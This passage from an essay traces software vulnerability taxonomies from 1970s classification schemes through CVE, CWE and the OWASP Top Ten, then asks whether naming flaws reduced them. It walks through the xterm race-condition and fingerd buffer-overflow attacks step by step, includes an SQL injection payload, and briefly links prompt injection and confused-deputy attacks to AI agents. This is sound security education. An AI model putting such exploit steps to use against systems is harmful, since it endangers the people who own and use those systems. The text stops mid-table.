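These seven classes covered only operating systems. Abbott and colleagues briefly described five other headings, for flaws in buildings, staff, procedures, hardware and applications. They defined a taxonomy as "a system of arrangement" and didn't promise that every flaw would have just one place in it. Some of their examples could go in two places. Under logic errors, for instance, they describe a system that starts printing the contents of memory while it is still checking whether the user may see them, which is surely a timing flaw too.

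The report also has an example of a "confused-deputy" routine, twelve years before Hardy's paper of that name. The routine checks a request properly when a user makes it directly, but not when another routine passes it on. In 1976, Abbott and colleagues filed this as one example under incomplete parameter validation, one of their seven classes. Some people now think the same problem is behind most attacks on AI agents.

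ARPA also paid for a more ambitious project, Protection Analysis, at the Information Sciences Institute in California. Its 1978 final report, *Protection Analysis*, by Bisbey and Hollingworth, describes a search for ways to detect flaws in existing software automatically. *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, by Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek, describes the method, which was to write a formal description of a type of error and then look for matches. The computer scientist Peter Neumann arranged the project's findings into nine classes under four headings: improper protection, improper validation, improper synchronization, and the wrong choice of operation or operand. The attempt to automate detection failed. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2005 paper by Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw that presents its own taxonomy, says that the project had no complete procedure for turning a known flaw into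 a pattern and never published its database.

In 1994 Carl Landwehr and three co-authors asked three separate questions about each flaw: how it got in, when it got in, and where in the system it appears. Tsipenyuk and colleagues like this scheme because the answers suggest remedies. If most flaws get in by accident, for example, it makes sense to spend more on code review. But someone who finds a flaw in an old program often can't tell whether its author put it there on purpose, so they can't answer the first question.

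The older schemes lacked a decision procedure. Taimur Aslam's master's thesis at Purdue University (1995) supplied one, in which the classifier answers a set of questions about the flaw for each category. Aslam was organising a database of flaws in the UNIX operating system, and divided them into coding faults, operational faults (such as a program installed with the wrong permissions) and environment faults, which depend on the particular machine. The database gave each flaw an identification number so people could match reports of it from different sources. Shaieb and Hale, in *VAOS* (2026), see this as an early version of what CVE later did for the whole field.

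### One class per flaw

Bishop and Bailey's *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* tested these schemes against the strict definition of a taxonomy, in which a decision procedure gives every flaw exactly one class. The report describes that class as a unique ordered tuple, which lists the branches from the top of the tree down to the flaw. In Aslam's scheme, input that overruns the space reserved for it might have the tuple (coding fault, condition validation error, boundary condition error).

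They wanted a taxonomy that would help designers anticipate flaws and help monitoring software detect attempts to exploit them. They also wanted to count the flaws in each class, so that an organisation could see which classes were largest and put its effort there. This only works if every flaw has one class. If many flaws could go under either of two headings, the larger heading may just be the one the classifier preferred.

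One of the two flaws they used as tests was in xterm, a program that displays a terminal window on UNIX systems. It can save everything the user types and sees to a log file. It also has to run as root, the account with power over the whole machine, so its programmers added a check that the user is allowed to write to the chosen file. The attack goes like this:

1. The user asks xterm to keep its log in an existing file that belongs to her.
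2. xterm checks that she may write to that file, and she may.
3. Before xterm opens the file, she deletes it and links its name to the system's password file.
4. xterm opens the name it has just checked, which now leads to the password file, and adds the log to the end.
5. She uses this to create a new root account with no password.

This is another confused deputy, although this time the programmers had seen the danger and tried to prevent it. Their check gave the correct result when it ran, but that result was out of date by the time xterm relied on it.

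Three pieces of software take part: xterm, the attacker's program and the operating system. The flaw looks different from each, and the two older schemes have a class for every view:

| Viewpoint | What went wrong | Protection Analysis class | RISOS class |
|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | The name led to one file during the check and another during the opening | Improper change | Asynchronous validation |
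| The attacker's program | It could delete a file that xterm was about to use | Improper deallocation or deletion | Exploitable logic error |
| The operating system | It handled the check and the opening as unrelated requests | Improper indivisibility | Inconsistent parameter validation |

The attacker's row fits least well, but a careful person could defend any of these answers. The answers also lead to different repairs. Someone who blames xterm will rewrite xterm, while someone who blames the operating system will add a single operation that both checks and opens a file, which would help other programs too.

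A flaw's class also changes with the level of detail. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) applies the RISOS classes to a flaw of this kind at successively higher levels. At the level of individual requests to the operating system, the flaw is inconsistent parameter validation, because nothing checks that two consecutive requests concern the same object. At a higher level it is a race between two programs, so it belongs under asynchronous validation. Higher still, it is an exploitable logic error, because one program can delete something that another is using. Always classifying at the third level, say, wouldn't solve the problem, because systems don't have the same levels. Bishop mentions one operating system with six levels and another with fifteen.

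A different kind of flaw gives the same result. The 1988 Internet worm exploited fingerd, a server program that gives out information about a computer's users. Fingerd reserved 512 bytes for the name in a request but didn't check the name's length. An attacker could send 536 bytes, with a small program in the first 512. The other 24 overwrote the return address, which tells fingerd where to continue after reading the request, so that it ran the attacker's program instead. Under Protection Analysis, Bishop classifies this flaw as improper validation from fingerd's perspective, a wrong operand from the attacker's, and improper isolation from the operating system's. The flaw also falls into three different classes under RISOS.

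Aslam's scheme does better. The fingerd flaw is a boundary condition error from the viewpoint of both the attacking program and the program under attack, and only the operating system's viewpoint turns it into an environment fault. Bishop grants that the scheme has a proper decision procedure, although his summary then says that all three schemes fail on both requirements. Tsipenyuk and colleagues disagree with him about uniqueness. They call Aslam's the only precise scheme they reviewed, with each vulnerability in exactly one category. Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a doctoral thesis from Aslam's own university, calls the earlier classifications ambiguous, Aslam's and Landwehr's included, and puts part of the blame on conflicting definitions of words like "vulnerability" and "fault". (Bishop was on Krsul's examination committee.)

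Both views of Aslam's scheme can be right. Two people who ask its questions about the same program will probably reach the same answer, but the scheme has no rule for choosing the program. One that always used the viewpoint of the program needing repair might have helped. Bishop considered recording a class for each of the three viewpoints, but rejected this because the classes overlap even when the viewpoint is fixed.

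### Conditions instead of classes

By 1999 Bishop had stopped asking for one class per flaw and explicitly allowed vulnerabilities to fall into several. The new paper also requires each class to correspond to one yes-or-no question. "Is this a coding fault or an environmental fault?" is a bad question because the answer may be both. Bishop would split it into two questions and record both answers.

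The unit of this scheme is the primitive condition, something that must be true for the flaw to exist. The xterm flaw needs two:

- xterm leaves a gap between checking the file name and opening the file.
- An attacker can change which file the name leads to.

The fingerd flaw needs four:

- The program doesn't check the length of the input.
- The user can alter the note that says where the program continues.
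- The program doesn't check that the input looks like a user name or network address.
- The computer will run words that arrived as data.

Removing any one condition prevents the attack. If fingerd checked the length, the extra 24 bytes would never reach the note. If the computer did not run data as instructions, the attacker could still overwrite the note but would only cause a crash. So either fingerd's maintainers or the computer's designers could stop the attack, without agreeing on what kind of flaw it is.

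Filing each flaw in a single class hides these options. Someone who reads "improper validation" beside the fingerd flaw will think of checking the input but has no reason to ask whether the computer should run data at all. Confusion between data and instructions, which David C sees behind both buffer overflows and prompt injection, is one of four necessary conditions here, and each of the four is a root cause of the attack.

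The theft of the price list also required several conditions to hold at once, and a single code such as ASI01 covers only the first of them.

Bishop also hoped that conditions would help people prevent flaws that nobody had found yet. Suppose a system has ten possible conditions. They can combine in

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

ways. Most of those combinations won't be vulnerabilities, but a tool that finds and removes one condition rules out every combination that includes it, 512 in all. Looking for ten conditions should also be much easier than looking for hundreds of separate flaws.

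To compare two flaws *a* and *b*, Bishop counts the conditions they share:

distance(*a*, *b*) = |C(*a*) ∩ C(*b*)|

Here C(*a*) is the set of conditions that flaw *a* needs. "Distance" is an odd name for this number, because it rises as the flaws become more alike. The xterm and fingerd flaws share no conditions, so their distance is zero. The number works well as a measure of similarity, and any value above zero means that one repair could fix both flaws.

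The scheme also had problems, some of which Bishop admits. In one example, an attacker's computer impersonates another on a network. The attacker has to predict a number that the victim will choose and keep the impersonated computer from replying. Making the number unpredictable is supposed to remove the first condition, but as Bishop says, the attacker can still guess, so the attack only becomes harder. The viewpoint problem also came back. Bishop thought that each flaw might need three sets of conditions, one per viewpoint, and wrote that the area "clearly needs more study".

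Bishop's central hypothesis also reintroduces uniqueness, in the form of a claim that every vulnerability has one smallest set of independent conditions. The paper supports this with three worked examples but leaves the question open. Two analysts could easily write different lists for fingerd, for instance if one merged the conditions about length and content into a single failure to check input. They would at least be disagreeing about facts they could test on the machine.

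### Names first, classes later

At MITRE, meanwhile, Mann and Christey had the more practical problem of matching flaws across products that used different names for them. Their solution was a plain list. Slides by MITRE (2015) trace the idea to an exercise bike in the company's fitness centre and to a 1998 *Scientific American* article about the periodic table, which gave them their comparison with chemistry.

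Mann and Christey presented their proposal for CVE at a Purdue workshop in January 1999. They cited Bishop and Bailey's critique when discussing levels of abstraction. Each entry in their list would have only a unique name and a short description. They had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, but found even this unworkable. If specialists couldn't agree on how to describe an operating system, they were unlikely to agree on the nature of a vulnerability.

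The saving was large. To connect *n* databases directly, someone has to maintain a separate table for each pair:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Mapping 20 databases directly to one another takes 190 tables, one for each pair. Mapping each database to a common list takes only 20. This loses some precision, because the common list may omit details of a flaw that two databases both record. Mann and Christey accepted the loss because in practice nobody was maintaining the 190 tables.

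Administrators also stood to gain from common names for flaws. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), the flaw that became CVE-1999-0067 reportedly had ten names in vendors' databases, which made it hard to match a warning with its fix.

CVE's editors still had to choose a level of abstraction, because they had to decide whether two similar bugs were one entry or two. Mann and Christey settled this by convention. They copied the usual level of detail in existing tools, which was narrower than "buffer overflow" and broader than a single fault in a single piece of software. They also allowed an entry in another database to equal a CVE entry, include it along with others, or only overlap with it.

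Some users wanted the structure that CVE lacked. In the October 1999 mailing-list thread *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, Aylward (1999) quotes Ted Doty, who worked for a company that sold a scanner. Doty's customers liked to ask for all the high-risk checks that affected file transfers on a particular system, and CVE had no way of grouping entries like that. Although the thread's title called CVE a taxonomy, Aylward compared it to a concordance, a book that shows where the same word appears in different versions of the Bible, and Shostack (1999) was delighted with the comparison.

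Shaieb and Hale compared ten vulnerability databases from the past five decades, using a list of 19 attributes that they think a database should record. They found large differences, especially in information about context, such as what access an attacker needs. Modern databases can work together because they share CVE's names for flaws, but they still differ in what else they record about each one.

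### From kingdoms to overlapping views

A name helps people find the repair for a known flaw, but it doesn't teach programmers how to avoid the next one. Tsipenyuk and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that would teach this, and they gave up theoretical completeness for it. They sorted coding errors into seven "kingdoms", a number chosen because people can hold about seven things in mind, and added an eighth for problems outside the code. Each kingdom contains specific errors, which they call phyla. The xterm flaw would be a "file access race condition" in the kingdom Time and State.

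"Seven Pernicious Kingdoms" has no single principle for naming errors. A buffer overflow is named after the attack, while its kingdom, Input Validation and Representation, is named after the check that the programmer forgot. The three people who wrote it thought programmers would find this natural, and they may well have been right. But the categories also overlap. "Least Privilege Violation" is in the kingdom Security Features, while a failure to follow the principle of least privilege also appears under API Abuse. The choice of errors also had a commercial side. Two of the three worked for Fortify Software, which sold tools that scan source code, and every error in the taxonomy is one that such a tool can find. Broader mistakes in a system's design mostly fall outside it.

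The same year, Steve Christey of MITRE drafted PLOVER, a list that sorted nearly 300 specific types of error into 28 main categories. It became the starting point for CWE, the list of weakness types. Christey had worked up from individual CVE entries, while the older taxonomies began with general classes and worked down.

CWE deals with both of Bishop and Bailey's problems by labeling each weakness with its level of abstraction. From most general to most specific, the levels are pillar, class, base and variant. Improper Access Control is a pillar, and a password written into a program's code is a variant. The xterm flaw is an example of CWE-367, a base weakness in which a program checks something that can change before the program uses it. Two people can still choose different entries for the same flaw, but they can see from the labels when one entry is more general than the other.

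CWE also arranges the same weaknesses into several views for different readers, and one view still uses the seven kingdoms. On its *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* page, where the kingdoms are called "phyla", MITRE recommends this view to software developers but prohibits using the view's number to classify real vulnerabilities.

Bishop's conditions closely resemble CWE's composites, which are sets of weaknesses that must all be present at once. According to MITRE, removing any one of them "eliminates or sharply reduces the risk". "Sharply reduces" allows for cases like the attacker who can still guess the number. But composites are special entries in CWE, whereas Bishop wanted to describe every flaw this way.

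### Was uniqueness a reasonable demand?

It was reasonable to want consistent classification for counting flaws. To know whether timing flaws are becoming rarer, an organisation has to classify the xterm flaw the same way every year. But a rule that fixes the viewpoint and the level of detail in advance is enough for that. Even a fairly arbitrary rule would give comparable totals, provided everyone followed it.

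Bishop and Bailey went further, asking for classes that would give the same answer from every viewpoint, as zoology seems to do for animals. But zoologists also revise their classes. Mann and Christey point out that they once treated the grizzly, the Kodiak bear and the California golden bear as separate species and now treat them as one. Zoologists have a community that can settle such questions and change its mind. They can also rely on an animal having one line of descent, whoever is looking at it. No committee could give security researchers an equivalent. The xterm flaw, for example, came from a program, an operating system and a user's permissions, and changing any of them would have prevented it.

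The drawback of moving to names was that a list of known flaws can't show researchers where to look for new ones. Chemists could use the gaps in Mendeleev's table to look for new elements, and Bishop hoped that conditions would do something similar for flaws. Mann and Christey never claimed that a list could do this. They expected classification to continue alongside CVE, but thought nobody should have to wait for it.

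OWASP's codes for AI agents fall between the two approaches. They look like CVE numbers, but each covers a broad group of problems instead of one flaw in one product, so two companies can't use them to establish whether they suffered the same attack. The codes also have no general rule for choosing a viewpoint or level of detail. The closest is M and Goodman's draft rule, which covers only cases where one agent gets another to cause harm.

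## What happened when the web Top Ten became a standard?

Once companies were using the web Top Ten as a standard, a place on it became valuable. In 2017 the project's leaders proposed an entry that closely matched a product one of their companies sold. After a dispute, the project got new leaders and a new method, which dealt with much of the conflict of interest. The categories have been harder to fix, because keeping the list at ten means merging or dropping old entries whenever a new one is added.

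### From awareness to obligation

Jeff Williams wrote the first edition in 2002, and OWASP published it the following year. Williams later described its evidence as "just anecdotal" in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*. The list was still useful because an application can have hundreds of kinds of flaw. John Steven of the software company Synopsys told TechBeacon that a list of ten gave businesses of any size something they could manage.

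Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he opened it with a warning not to use it as a standard. In the foreword to the final 2017 edition, OWASP (2017) acknowledged that the list had become "the de facto application security standard".

The list became a standard partly through regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission and PCI DSS, the security rules for businesses that handle card payments, are among those that cite it, according to TechBeacon. In TechBeacon's *OWASP Top 10 2017 final*, Ed Moyle of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, called inclusion on the list "a de facto regulatory requirement" for merchants, banks and payment processors. The requirement then extends to the cloud companies that serve them.

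Vendors and trainers also adopted the list. Makers of vulnerability scanners and bug-bounty portals sort their findings by its categories, according to TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update*. Hunt, who taught an online course about the list, reported in *New Pluralsight Course* that more than 32,000 people had taken it in roughly five years. MITRE suggests that customers use the list in contracts to tell software suppliers the minimum they expect. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) is a 52-page document that matches the ten entries to a catalogue of compliance controls.

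For most of these uses, OWASP recommends the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a longer set of testable requirements. It calls the ASVS "the only acceptable choice" for tool vendors. A scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, for example, but finding out whether anyone acts on the logs requires interviewing staff and looking at past incidents. Van der Stock told Pivot Point Security that nobody should rely on the Top Ten for applications that "can kill people, or run the economy". NVISO, a company that tests applications, writes in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) that asking for a test "according to the Top 10" is as ill-advised as selling one.

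OWASP has not always been so clear. In the 2017 edition, it described the entries as "testable" to help organisations adopt them, and pointed mainly "large and high performing organizations" to the ASVS, so a small company could reasonably have concluded that the Top Ten was the standard for everyone else.

### A7: Insufficient Attack Protection

In April 2017, Williams and his co-leader, Dave Wichers, released a draft of the new edition that added two entries. Underprotected APIs covered the interfaces programs use to communicate. A7, Insufficient Attack Protection, required applications to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. NetSPI's *Application Self Protection* quotes the leaders' reason for A7, which was that most applications in their data lacked even basic abilities to do this.

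Williams was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security. The company sold Contrast Protect, a runtime application self-protection (RASP) product, which runs inside an application and blocks attacks on it. Wichers's company, Aspect Security, was a Contrast customer. Contrast had become a corporate sponsor of OWASP in January 2015 (OWASP, 2015).

Williams introduced the draft in *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10*, a post on the blog of his company, Contrast Security. In a single paragraph, he explains A7, dismisses web application firewalls (filters that inspect traffic before it reaches an application) as ineffective, and says that Contrast Protect "effectively blocks attacks".

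James Kettle of PortSwigger, which makes web security testing tools, told TechBeacon there was "a fair amount of evidence" that A7 was a cynical attempt to sell products. Steven said that if the list was just ten things vendors like to talk about, OWASP should rename it. Mic Whitehorn-Gillam of the consultancy Secure Ideas found the allegation unsettling but thought there was too little evidence to be sure.

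Williams replied that the project was the most open at OWASP and that anyone could contribute data. Critics had made similar accusations about Aspect over the previous edition. He said that both companies gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection, and that the existence of more than 20 RASP vendors suggested a real need. The list had also included issues on expert advice before the data supported them, such as cross-site request forgery (CSRF) in 2007. In a CSRF attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to a site where she is logged in.

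The staff member who oversaw OWASP's projects also defended the process. He said he had seen no violation of the rules, and thought any list of only ten risks would have "perceived winners and losers". OWASP pointed out in a blog post that the call for data had been public since May 2016, that anyone could download the results, and that the draft was open for comment.

These points about openness are fair, but they don't address the complaint about A7. Many critics objected that the public data didn't support the entry, so publishing the data could hardly reassure them. OWASP also let project leaders decide the content of their projects, so Williams and Wichers could follow every rule and still choose an entry that helped one of their companies.

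The critics had their own interests. Kettle and Steven both worked for companies that sold security testing, and Williams suggested that people who make a living by attacking applications might dislike software that blocks them. This doesn't establish anyone's motives.

### Two objections

Waratek also sold RASP and could have expected more business from A7, but it asked OWASP to remove the entry. In its statement, Waratek separated two objections that other critics often treated as one.

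The first is about who decides. Waratek argued that vendors should supply data and advice, but that no vendor that appears to benefit should lead the project. This argument would apply even if A7 were an excellent entry, and OWASP could address it by changing the leaders.

Waratek's other objection was that the lack of a particular product or process "is not a vulnerability in the classic sense". That objection would apply even if someone with nothing to sell had proposed A7. As juerkkil (2017) put it in *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released*, an application without a firewall isn't exploitable unless it also has a real flaw, and developers should fix that flaw anyway. If they use parameterised queries, for example, there is no SQL injection for a firewall to stop.

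The best reply came from raesene, a security blogger with no product to promote, who pointed out that the list's title refers to risks, not vulnerabilities. Many applications already lock an account after several wrong passwords, and raesene wanted them to react to other signs of attack too, such as a submitted form containing a value that its menu doesn't offer. He added that nobody had called the push for two-factor login a sales pitch for one company's tokens.

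A missing defence can be a flaw. Without account lockout or some other limit on guesses, an attacker can keep trying passwords until one works. The final 2017 edition lists CWE-799, a failure to limit how often someone can interact with a program, as an additional risk to consider. That weakness is specific enough to test, but "Insufficient Attack Protection" covered every kind of attack, so a tester could not tell when an application had enough protection. ASI07 in the Agentic Top 10 also covers missing controls, but its definition at least names them.

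### New leaders and a new method

Williams and Wichers handed the project to van der Stock in late May 2017, and OWASP's summit in London rejected the draft in June. Van der Stock recruited Neil Smithline, Torsten Gigler and Brian Glas, who had already published his own analysis of the draft's data. OWASP (2017) wrote in its summary of the summit that it would ask its board to require each flagship project to have at least two leaders from two different firms.

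In August the new team said it would use data to choose eight of the ten entries and a survey of practitioners to choose the other two (OWASP, 2017). Each entry should have a direct cause, and developers should be able to deal with it without paying for tools or services. A7 probably would not have met that last requirement, since TechBeacon thought most organisations would need a firewall or RASP to comply with A7.

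The team also began counting the share of applications with at least one instance of a flaw, rather than the total number of instances. An automated tool reports every instance it finds, while a human tester usually reports the flaw once and gives examples. If the same mistake appears on 4,000 pages of a website, the tool might add 4,000 to the total and the tester one. Under the new method, the site would count once either way. The final edition used 23 data sets covering about 114,000 applications.

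The survey drew 516 responses. The team judged that the first, second and fourth choices fitted into existing categories, so it added the third and fifth as new entries. These were Insecure Deserialization, which concerns programs that rebuild stored data without checking it, and Insufficient Logging and Monitoring.

The logging entry raised the second objection again. When announcing the final edition, van der Stock admitted that many people considered the entry a missing control rather than a weakness. OWASP (2017) kept it because practitioners had voted for it and organisations were taking more than half a year to detect breaches. Security Innovation's *OWASP Top Ten for 2017* had originally suggested narrowing A7 to logging. The August update described the list as having "always been about missing controls", along with flawed and unused ones, and A7 would have qualified under that definition.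 The reform therefore changed who chose the entries and how, but not whether a missing defence belongs on the list.

To rank the entries, the team gave each one a score from 1 to 3 on four factors:

risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) / 3 × technical impact

Injection scored (3 + 2 + 3) / 3 × 3 = 8, the highest on the list. The entries in second, third and fourth place all scored 7, and those in fifth, sixth and seventh all scored 6. Cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other people's browsers, fell from third place to seventh. It scored the same as Broken Access Control in fifth, so two of the four places it fell were due to how the team ordered ties.

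Miessler (2017), in *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, had warned at the summit against trusting such calculations too much. Each vendor's data reflects the flaws that its tools and staff look for, and a few experts then decide what the list should look like. Miessler thought the results were usually good, but wanted OWASP to be honest about the process and to add data from real breaches.

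Security companies still supply most of the data. In Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021), Glas reports that 12 of that edition's 13 contributors were security companies. The article's biographical note lists Glas as a part-time adviser to Contrast's research group. That role matters less than Williams's position did, because Glas was one of four leaders and described the method publicly. Still, the new rules didn't separate the list from the industry.

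### Naming causes

The new leaders also wanted to name the causes of problems instead of their symptoms. Glas compares this to medicine, where "my arm hurts" is a symptom and a fractured bone is the cause. A team that hears it has weak encryption knows where to start, without first having to find out why its data leaked.

The clearest example is Sensitive Data Exposure, the third entry in 2017, which became Cryptographic Failures in 2021. The new name describes a cause, but data can leak for other reasons. In 2017, OWASP put CWE-359, the exposure of private information, under Sensitive Data Exposure. MITRE's mapping of the 2025 draft puts it under Broken Access Control, next to the even broader CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", so a category named after a cause still contains the symptom.

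OWASP promises in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* that the 2025 edition will focus on root causes "as much as possible", but concedes that the CWE entries it sorts are a mixture of root causes and symptoms. Invicti's *OWASP Top 10* describes Injection as the only symptom left among the ten titles. That seems slightly generous to the list, because poor logging usually helps an attacker stay unnoticed rather than get in, and Software Supply Chain Failures describes where a problem came from more than what went wrong.

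An outside tester can see what an application does wrong, but NVISO points out that the tester often can't tell whether the cause is a bad design or a mistake in implementing a good one. Finding out may require the source code or a conversation with the developers. The Insecure Design category, which OWASP added in 2021, may therefore be good advice for designers but a poor label for test results.

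### Always ten

Adding an entry to a list of ten means removing one or merging two. NVISO counts 12 additions and 7 removals since 2003. Ten original entries plus 12, minus 7, leaves 15, so at least five must have been merged into others. The most recent removal was in 2017, and OWASP has since made room only by merging entries.

Access control shows how arbitrary the boundaries between categories can be. The earliest lists treated it as one category, later lists split it in two, and the 2017 list merged the two again. Williams and Wichers proposed the merger, which Williams said was to "make space" for their two new entries. The next team rejected both entries but kept the merger. At least one person on the project's mailing list had considered the split artificial, so the merger may still have produced a better category.

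The case for merging XSS into Injection was weaker, by van der Stock's own account. In 2017 he kept them apart because XSS would have "swamped" discussion of the other injections and needed very different fixes. He promised to defend this decision until XSS had become as rare as CSRF, which he couldn't yet foresee. The team merged them in the next edition. In 2025 OWASP described Injection as ranging from frequent, low-impact XSS to rarer, more harmful SQL injection, so a developer can't tell from the category's single rank which of the two to worry about.

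Server-side request forgery (SSRF) had its own entry only in the 2021 edition, in tenth place. In this attack, someone gets a server to send a request they couldn't send themselves, for example to a machine inside the company's network, which makes the server a confused deputy. Glas says the data didn't justify including SSRF, but the survey did. In 2025, OWASP moved it into Broken Access Control, the top entry.

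| Flaw | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1st, in Injection | 3rd, in Injection | 5th, in Injection |
| Cross-site scripting | 7th, as its own entry | 3rd, in Injection | 5th, in Injection |
| Server-side request forgery | Outside the ten | 10th, as its own entry | 1st, in Broken Access Control |
| Cross-site request forgery | Outside the ten, after 8th place in 2013 | 1st, in Broken Access Control | 1st, in Broken Access Control |

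Van der Stock celebrated the decline of CSRF when he dropped it from the list in 2017, and it later returned as one of many weaknesses in a broad category. Someone who knew only these ranks might wrongly think that both kinds of request forgery had become the most urgent problem on the web. Injection fell two places in 2021 even though the category had just expanded to include XSS.

The categories have grown along with the data:

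| Edition | Applications in the data | Weakness types considered | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 114,000 | 35 | 516 |
| 2021 | More than 500,000 | Almost 400 | Almost 450 |
| 2025 | More than 2.8 million | 589 | 221 |

The last survey figure comes from *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. The ten categories in the 2025 list contain 248 weakness types, about a quarter of those in CWE. OWASP limits each category to 40, and Broken Access Control already has 40, so the next weakness that belongs there will have to replace one or go in another category.

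Using the list for compliance also encouraged this growth. Glas explains that some programming languages and frameworks had already eliminated whole categories from the 2017 list, which were narrow, but trainers still had to teach all ten for compliance. Some developers therefore sat through lessons about flaws they were unlikely to produce. With broader categories, a company can choose the weaknesses that affect its own languages and still cover every entry. OWASP gives a similar reason for not publishing a list of ten single weaknesses, and adds that different testers may record the same flaw under different CWE numbers.

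Martin Jartelius of the security company Outpost24 told Mello, in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk*, that OWASP was now grouping problems "that are only loosely related". He still valued the shared vocabulary and understood why nobody wanted a Top 15. In the same article, Williams dismissed most of the 2025 changes as renaming and said the new entry on mishandled errors revived one from the 2000s. He also regretted that the team had ignored data on real attacks, though his company sells protection against them. Miessler had made a similar complaint in 2017.

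A more reliable comparison would track individual weaknesses instead of categories. OWASP now asks contributors how many applications they tested each year and how many had at least one instance of each CWE. It could use these counts to publish a rate for XSS in every edition, whatever its category. The rate would still depend on who sent in data, since contributors change between editions and the applications companies pay to have tested are not a random sample of the web.

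## Did naming software flaws reduce them?

Naming a flaw does not seem to be enough to make it rare. SQL injection has had a known remedy for more than twenty years, yet in 2025 it was second on MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, behind cross-site scripting. The best evidence of a real decline comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where memory errors became much less common as Google wrote more of its new code in languages that prevent most of them. Names helped people count these flaws and argue for fixing them, but it is hard to show that any list made programmers write fewer of them.

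### SQL injection and the one-line fix

The database system MySQL introduced prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, in 2004, according to CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) Here is the same request for a customer's orders, written first the unsafe way and then as a parameterised query:

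```
db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

The first line pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command selects every order where the customer is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders. In the second line, the question mark is a placeholder for the name, and the database treats whatever goes there as a value, so it searches for a customer called `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

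The second line isn't longer than the first, and the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type. The main alternative is sanitisation, in which the program removes or alters dangerous characters. CISA and the FBI call this brittle, hard to enforce across a large company, and often possible to bypass.

CISA and the FBI issued an alert about SQL injection in March 2024, after attackers used the flaw in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. They urged senior executives at software makers to order a formal review of their code, and customers to ask whether their suppliers had done one. People had been calling the flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. It was sixth in the 2019 list, which Security Magazine reproduced.

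David C's view that SQL injection is now rare in websites could still be right. CVE covers flaws in software products, so MITRE's count usually excludes flaws in a company's own website. A carelessly written plug-in with few users can also add as much to the count as a flaw in a widely used product. Neither source gives the share of programs that use parameterised queries throughout, which would be the most direct measure of adoption.

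Convenience may explain some of the remaining flaws. Erik Poll, in *LangSec revisited* (2018), notes that programmers who know the benefits of prepared statements may still build commands by joining pieces of text, because it is easier. The designers of the experimental programming language Wyvern tried to remove this temptation by making the safe way just as easy to write. Similarly, CISA and the FBI suggest that companies use software libraries that make the safe method the default, and check new code whenever a programmer submits it. These measures don't depend on programmers remembering what SQL injection is.

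### Cross-site scripting and typed interfaces

Cross-site scripting resembles SQL injection, except that the attack runs in a visitor's browser instead of the database. It was already on MITRE's first Top 25 in 2009, as Joe Jarzombek (2025) pointed out in an email to CWE's board.

The usual defence is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning. If a comment on a news site contains `<script>`, for example, the site can send `&lt;script&gt;` instead. The browser then displays the tag as text instead of running it. Remembering to do this everywhere is difficult, so it is tempting to automate.

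An early attempt to automate escaping went badly. PHP, a language for building websites, had a setting called magic_quotes that added a backslash before certain characters in everything visitors sent. But file names, web addresses, database queries and pages all need different escaping, and when text arrives, a program often can't know where it will be used. PHP's developers removed the setting in 2012.

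Poll describes Google's approach as escaping text when the program outputs it. Google's Closure Templates are page layouts with gaps for the program to fill. The template software detects whether a gap is in, for example, ordinary text or a link address, and applies the right escaping. It also distinguishes text the programmer wrote from text that came from a user, so the programmer doesn't have to choose the treatment each time.

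Google then added typed interfaces. A type is a label on a value that determines what the program may do with it. Text with the type SafeHtml is safe to put in a page, and programmers can create it in only a few approved ways. If the function that changes the page accepts only SafeHtml, a programmer can't pass it a visitor's comment by mistake. A 2017 proposal called Trusted Types aimed to extend this to the browser's own functions for changing a page. FIDES, Microsoft's defence for AI agents, uses a related idea by labelling data as trusted or untrusted.

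Poll reports that Google showed automatic escaping to be practical in its templates, but gives no count of flaws before and after, so the paper doesn't show how much escaping reduced XSS at Google. Poll also thought the struggle against XSS was "by no means finished", because attackers had found ways to use scripts already on a page to turn harmless-looking text into running code.

Outside companies with such systems, the counts are discouraging. XSS ranked first on the Top 25 in both 2024 and 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports more than 3,000 additional records labeled XSS compared with the year before, and almost 1,000 more for SQL injection. IBM's *CISA and FBI release secure by design alert on cross-site scripting* reports that the two agencies have also issued an alert about XSS.

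### Memory errors and a change of language

Memory errors are much older. The fingerd flaw that the 1988 Internet worm exploited was one, and seven of the 25 entries on MITRE's 2025 list are names for them:

| Place in 2025 | MITRE's name | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Out-of-bounds write | Writes outside the space it reserved |
| 7 | Use after free | Keeps using memory it has given back |
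| 8 | Out-of-bounds read | Reads outside the space it reserved |
| 11 | Classic buffer overflow | Copies input without checking that it fits |
| 13 | NULL pointer dereference | Follows an address that leads nowhere |
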